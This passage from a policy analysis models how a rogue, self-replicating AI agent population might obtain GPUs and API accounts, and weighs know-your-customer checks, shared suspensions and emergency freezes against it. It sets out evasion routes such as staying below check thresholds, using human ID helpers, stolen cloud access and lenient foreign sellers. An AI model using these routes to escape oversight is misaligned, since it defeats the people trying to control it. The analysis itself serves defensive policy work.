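In mid-October, an index of actual transactions at specialist clouds put the price of renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The table shows what each price would mean for a growing agent population.

| Size | Cost per day at $2.74 an hour | Cost per day at $3.53 an hour |
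|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs | $526 | $678 |
| 300 GPUs | $19,700 | $25,400 |
| 8,000 GPUs | $526,000 | $678,000 |

At the lower price, about $2.74 per GPU-hour, running 8,000 H100s costs $192 million a year. H200s have more memory, and at an assumed $5 an hour, 8,000 of them would cost $960,000 a day, or about $350 million a year. The Chapman scheme earned about $17 million in three years, enough to run 8,000 H100s for about a month at the lower price.

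The population also has to pay rent on its GPUs while it grows toward the target. The total is about $3.4 million in the 12-day case and nearly $44 million in the 146-day case, because the slower population spends months paying for thousands of GPUs before it has all 8,000. Slower growth gives the agents more time to earn the money, but they have to earn much more of it.

The population's income may grow along with its costs, however, so total cost can mislead. At $2.74 an hour, the agents on each H100 have to earn $66 a day, or the population will lose even its first server once its savings run out. If they can earn that much, ten times as many GPUs will earn ten times as much, and money won't limit the population until customers run out of work for it or somebody asks where the payments are going. The best direct evidence suggests that earning this much would be hard, since Claude Opus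 4.7 earned nothing in its four attempts to make money. Newer models may do better, and a criminal agent might do better still.

Profit also limits how fast the agents can grow. Growing from 8 GPUs to 8,000 takes ten doublings. If the agents needed a month to double their income, they would need ten months to afford 8,000 GPUs, and identity checks that delayed them by 12 days would hardly matter. The checks add months only when the agents already have money or earn it quickly.

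The supply of GPUs is a separate limit, and it has loosened. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to buying drugs. More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Sellers with idle servers have more reason to accept customers they know little about, so the excess could raise *a* as well as lower the rent.

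### Accounts with AI companies

An agent that uses a model through an API does not pay for GPUs directly, and its costs have been falling. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose during the year while tokens became much cheaper. Low-cost open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic drove token prices down. Cost is therefore less likely to limit a population of agents that buys tokens from an AI company than one that rents GPUs.

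The number of accounts may not limit an unsanctioned agent population much either. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, about 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If a busy agent sends a thousand requests a day, that traffic could support about 3,000 agents, or roughly one per account. Legitimate businesses send far more than a thousand requests a day through a single account, so a population using ordinary commercial accounts could run on far fewer accounts.

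Where an AI company asks for government ID, finding someone willing to provide it could take an afternoon or several weeks, and there is no good evidence on which is more likely. Detection after sign-up is a more serious obstacle. If the provider learns to recognise one agent's instructions in the requests it receives, it can search all its accounts for the same text and close the matching ones together, which would lower *L* in the model for all of them at once.

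### Stolen access

An agent that takes over somebody else's account faces no sign-up check and may not even need a password. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents captured a program that was open to the whole internet and ran code from anyone who sent it (Moyo, 2026, *‘Agents find a way’ as AI attacks evolve*).

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes thefts of cloud and model access that left victims with fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, $500,000 would run 300 H100s for 25 days or 8,000 for just under a day. An agent population running on 8,000 H100s would therefore need another theft of that size every day.

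Theft is better suited to getting started. A few days on a stolen account might let an agent earn its first money or find a helper. To pay for its own servers after that, it would have to open accounts like any other customer.

### Estimates by size and route

These estimates are for a population with some starting money and perhaps one human helper, facing the checks in use in December 2026. They count only the delay the checks cause, including delay from later suspensions. For API accounts, the sizes are the numbers of agents the same GPUs would support (about 27, 1,000 and 27,000).

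| Size | Paid GPU accounts | API accounts | Stolen access |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-GPU server | Hours to a few days (high confidence) | Minutes to a few days, or weeks if the agent needs ID and has no helper (medium) | None from sign-up checks (high) |
| Hundreds of GPUs | Days to several weeks (medium) | Days to weeks (medium) | Almost none, but the access is unlikely to last (medium) |
| Thousands of GPUs | Months, and perhaps never (low) | Weeks to months (low) | Almost none, but theft alone is unlikely to reach this size (medium) |

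The estimate for one server is the most certain because it requires only one lenient seller, and several sellers' published terms are lenient enough. The estimate for thousands of GPUs is the least certain because raising *a* from 10 to 100 usable accounts a day changes the answer from "never" to 12 days. The judgement that a population that large would need months assumes that agents can't yet get a hundred usable accounts a day and also pay for them, and a single well-documented attempt could overturn that judgement.

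A wealthy backer could also overturn it. A company that signs one contract for 8,000 GPUs has a single account with a very large *q*, so the delay is the time its staff spend negotiating, which might be a few weeks. The seller would then have the company's name and signature, and could switch off all 8,000 GPUs at once.

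## What would make the delay longer, and at what cost?

The delay would be longest if nearly every seller required a separate verified person for each account able to run a capable model. The best-known proposals would not require this, because they focus on customers who rent thousands of GPUs, while an agent population can grow eight GPUs at a time. A rule that covered small orders would make honest customers pay more, wait longer and give up privacy.

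### A threshold built for training runs

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that US companies renting out computing power check their largest customers much as banks check theirs. The providers would verify these customers' registration, directors and owners, ask what the computing power was for, and report any that matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

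Customers would have to pass the checks once their total use of computing power reached roughly what it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of 2023. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they could calculate each customer's total without looking at the work. They would set warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached the threshold without passing the checks.

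Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 at full speed performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ sixteen-bit operations an hour, so the threshold is about 5.6 million GPU-hours.

| GPUs on one account | Time to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 29 days |
| 300 | About 2 years |
| 8 | About 79 years |

The scheme would therefore delay a wealthy backer who signed one huge contract, but not a population with a thousand small accounts.

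Egan and Heim left out small renters because they wanted to find the developers of the most powerful models. They thought that checking everyone who uses AI chips would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They expected most customers to be far above or far below the threshold. They also left out the computing power used to run finished models, which copies of an agent need, though they thought it might be worth overseeing later.

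In a footnote, they consider a self-replicating model that seeks more computing power like a computer worm, and recommend making sure that customers are "legitimate legal entities". Their threshold would not ensure this for small orders. They also suggest combining the scheme with light checks on all cloud customers, which might ensure it if those checks required more than an email address and a payment card.

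### Microsoft's call for a federal mandate

On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a US law requiring cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI on their machines and to report suspicious behaviour. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) presents the plan mainly as a way to limit China's access to advanced AI. Microsoft (2023) had already promised to support wider know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

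Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), the white paper behind the call, recommends that providers identify anyone obtaining "frontier-scale compute" or special access to high-risk model capabilities, find out who ultimately controls that access, and then watch for signs of misuse. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), the checks would also cover intermediaries.

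Checks on intermediaries could help with resellers. Continued monitoring could shorten the life of an agent's accounts and so limit how far it can grow. But eight GPUs are not frontier-scale by any ordinary definition, so the plan would barely slow the first few hundred.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks would matter more for open-weight models than for others. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that Microsoft wants to exempt open-weight models from government testing to spare smaller developers. Smith presents KYC checks as an extra layer of protection for these models, but a self-hosted agent could run one on a small order of computing power that no one screens.

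Smith wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027. KBY Technologies relays press reports that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto such a law. *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress* (Endicott, 2026) criticizes the plan as helping Microsoft and compares it to pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals. According to KBY Technologies, Microsoft responds that large providers should share their checking tools with small ones.

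### Counting GPUs instead of nationalities

The November 2026 export rule applies only to companies from arms-embargoed countries that rent the equivalent of about 760 H100s. An agent has no nationality, so a rule aimed at agents would have to depend on the size of the order instead.

Customers who know what triggers a check can try to avoid it. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers split their deposits to stay below that amount. Egan and Heim expect customers to split orders for computing power in the same way.

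But a GPU rental is harder to split across accounts than a cash payment. A copy of Kimi K3 needs sixteen linked H200s, and a customer can't normally link machines across two accounts. If sellers verified anyone who rented more than eight GPUs, every copy of K3 on H200s would have to run on a verified person's account.

Smaller models weaken this check. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B runs on two H100s, so a rule that covered it would have to apply to anyone using two or more GPUs, which would affect many students and small companies. As small models improve, the threshold would have to fall further.

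### Sharing suspensions between sellers

Suppose a helper has accounts at five sellers that don't share information, and each account lasts 180 days on average before its seller suspends it. If the first suspension closed all five, the accounts would last only 36 days on average. If all of a population's accounts worked this way, its ceiling would fall to a fifth of what it was.

US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, though Egan and Heim note that the authorities have already said a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats would probably be acceptable. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warns that sharing information about threats can expose companies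 to legal liability and privacy complaints. Congress could pass a law to protect these companies.

Sharing lists of suspended customers works only if sellers have verified documents to compare, since an agent can replace a suspended email address for free. Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful, because if one seller wrongly suspends a customer, the others may refuse that person too. Someone whose identity was stolen could be listed in place of the thief. Any shared list would need an expiry date and a way to appeal.

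### Checking existing accounts again

Sellers could ask customers for a new live selfie every 90 days. This would catch some stolen accounts, and accounts opened by people who sold their identity once and disappeared. An agent population would also need its human helpers to remain available for each new check.

Repeat checks work much better if each person may hold only one account. A population of agents with 1,000 accounts would face about 11 checks a day. If each check takes five minutes, one helper who held all the accounts could do them in under an hour a day. But if sellers allowed only one account per person across the whole market, the population would need about 1,000 people who stayed available.

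Honest companies would have trouble too, because the employee who opened the account may have left before the next check. Naming two responsible people would reduce that problem.

### What each change does to growth

The table starts from a case in the growth model where sellers accept ten new accounts a day, each account rents eight GPUs, and accounts last 180 days on average.

| Change | Time to 300 GPUs | Time to 8,000 GPUs | Ceiling in GPUs | Main effect |
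|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 days | 146 days | 14,400 | |
| Seven-day wait for every new account | 11 days | 153 days | 14,400 | Delay |
| Four GPUs per account instead of eight | 8 days | Never | 7,200 | Throttle and lower ceiling |
| Shared suspensions, with accounts lasting 36 days | 4 days | Never | 2,880 | Lower ceiling |
| A different verified person for each account, with one accepted a day | 42 days | Never | 1,440 | Throttle and lower ceiling |
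| Verified persons and shared suspensions together | Never | Never | 288 | Lower ceiling |

A waiting period is the easiest change for a seller to make, but it adds only a week to the delay. Requiring a different person for each account has a much larger effect if it cuts acceptances from ten a day to one. The figure of one a day is a guess, though the North Korean workers in the Chapman case used only about two new identities a month.

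### A responsible person behind each paying agent

Microsoft also recommends that every AI agent have its own identity and an "accountable owner". Sellers could apply this to payments by serving only agents that carry a credential from a verified person or company, known as the agent's principal.

As long as sellers of GPU time also accepted ordinary cards and wallets, an unsanctioned agent could pose as a human. If they refused every payment they couldn't trace to a verified principal, the number of principals would limit the agents' growth. But then no one could rent GPUs anonymously, even people with good reasons to do so.

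### The weakest seller

How well all of these measures work depends on how many sellers adopt them. Suppose sellers worldwide have a million GPUs for rent, and those with 98 percent of the GPUs check every customer perfectly. The checks would then limit agents to the other 20,000 GPUs, all of which they could rent if they had enough money to outbid other customers. That limit is well above the 8,000 GPUs in the growth model. To keep the agents below 300, sellers with more than 99.97 percent of the GPUs would have to check their customers.

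The ceiling could also rise, because sellers that did not check customers would attract people who dislike showing ID and could use the income to buy more GPUs. But investigators would have far fewer sellers to watch, and a population of agents that filled a large part of this small market would be easier to notice.

Some sellers will ignore a law that covers them. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely neglected their reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. FinCEN, which enforces that law, had $229 million in the 2024 federal budget. The Commerce Department expected to need two full-time employees to monitor compliance with its 2024 proposal on cloud customers, according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024).

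Sellers abroad are harder to reach. Egan and Heim propose starting with diplomacy and threatening to withhold American chips only as a last resort. They also want an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fail to meet them. It helps that American companies own most of the world's largest data centres, but 300 GPUs need less than a megawatt of power, so a small seller in almost any country could host them.

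### Objections from the industry

The Chamber of Commerce and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which represents mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud companies, urged the Commerce Department to drop or greatly narrow the identity checks it proposed in 2024. Their members would have had to pay for the checks, but several of their objections are strong.

#### Cost

The Commerce Department estimated that an identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites a survey in which banks reported spending 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program.

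The bank figures are probably a poor guide to checking one person's passport and face, which Anthropic's outside verifier does in minutes. Small sellers could hire such a company too. Much of the expected cost came from the proposal's breadth, since the Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared that it would cover even blogs and online storage. A rule limited to GPU rentals would avoid most of that cost, but small GPU sellers would still have to pay theirs.

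Voci asks for lighter duties for small providers. That would be fair to them, but agents could then buy from unchecked sellers. Basing the duties on the size of the customer's order, rather than the size of the seller, would avoid this.

#### Foreign customers

The Chamber argues that foreign cloud companies generally don't verify identities, so American ones would lose business to them, especially in Europe. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition adds that customers might move to sellers with weaker security. Both risks are real if the United States acts alone. Microsoft proposes a common international baseline for KYC checks to address this, but countries would need years to negotiate one.

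The Chamber proposes checking only customers from "countries of concern", or at least exempting allies. This would protect sales but do almost nothing about agents, because their helpers could come from any country. The Chamber also wants companies to have at least two years to set up a program once Commerce has decided whether to exempt them. If Congress passed a law in mid-2027 and allowed two years, the checks might not start until the second half of 2029.

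#### Privacy and people without papers

If a company keeps copies of passports, thieves can steal them. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition warns that identity checks would increase demand for stolen identities, and that people under repressive governments could lose services that protect them.

Leaving VPNs, web hosting and small servers out of the rule would protect most of those people. An outside verifier could also check the document, tell the seller only that the customer had passed, and delete the images soon afterwards. These steps could reduce the loss of privacy but not eliminate it, because somebody would still have to keep the customer's name for investigators to be able to find a helper.

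Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document, and sellers that check identity might have to turn them away. Few of them rent GPU servers now, but a strict rule would stop them from starting. Universities or employers could vouch for some of them, and sellers could offer everyone else a small amount of computing power without documents. Agents could use that allowance too, so it would have to be too small to run a capable model.

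#### Monitoring instead of identification

The industry mainly argues that watching for abuse works better than checking identities. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quotes a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee, which found that verifying foreign customers would be "unlikely to decrease" abuse by malicious foreign actors. Voci points out that criminals can lie about their identity or use stolen accounts, and that they move fast. In 2023, intruders took 62 minutes on average to spread from the first computer they broke into.

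This argument is persuasive for hackers, who may need a server for only an hour. A growing agent population needs servers for months, which gives slower checks time to work. The advisory committee also said that nobody had briefed it on rigorous studies of the alternatives, so it had little evidence for its conclusion about identity checks.

Monitoring also has little to detect when an agent pays its bills. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told Commerce that providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads". It was objecting to a duty to report AI training, but the same limit would make it hard for a provider to recognise an unsanctioned agent. Monitoring is more useful against agents that steal verified accounts.

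### Emergency checks

Some measures would be too burdensome to use every day but might be acceptable if an agent population were already spreading. Providers could freeze new sign-ups, recheck large accounts or suspend suspicious accounts. There seems to be no public record of cloud companies doing this together, so estimates of how quickly they could act are uncertain.

A company controls its own sign-up page, so it could probably stop accepting new customers within hours. It could also set every new account's GPU quota to zero, as the largest clouds often do already. But a freeze would stop growth without removing the agents that already have accounts. If those accounts last 180 days on average, a population with 8,000 GPUs would still have 4,000 after about four months.

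Rechecking large accounts would take longer. A seller could ask customers for a selfie and an ID within three days, but a person helping an AI agent could pass that check. Human reviewers might notice more, but at 40 accounts a day, they would need 50 days to review 2,000 accounts.

Suspending a known account takes minutes, but finding the right accounts is much harder. Suppose a seller has 100,000 customer accounts, 100 of which belong to agents. A test that flags 90 percent of the agents' accounts and 1 percent of the honest ones would flag 90 agent accounts and 999 honest ones. Suspending every flagged account would cut off about 11 innocent customers for each agent account.

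Providers' terms usually let them suspend accounts on suspicion, so they could act without a government order. They might hesitate, because they would lose sales and anger customers while their competitors stayed open. A government order would solve that problem, but no American law clearly lets an official order every cloud company to freeze sign-ups or recheck its customers. The 2021 executive order behind the Commerce proposal relies on emergency economic powers, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition argues that these do not extend to dealings between Americans. If that is right, an order based on them might not cover an American helper.

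Two of the proposals would change this. Egan and Heim would let a regulator tell a provider to pause or stop service to any customer who broke the rules of their scheme. Microsoft wants Congress to create powers in advance, ranging from demanding information to restricting access to computing power. It also recommends that countries name contact points and practise their response together, which would matter if agents moved abroad as soon as American sellers acted.

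Innocent customers would need protection from either kind of order. A hospital or small business could suffer serious harm if its servers suddenly stopped. Where the evidence is weak, a provider could first stop an account from growing and leave its current machines running. If it had to suspend the account, it could pause the machines without deleting anything, which would also preserve evidence. A person could then review any appeal within a day or two. An emergency could produce thousands of appeals at once, so providers would need to have extra reviewers ready in advance.
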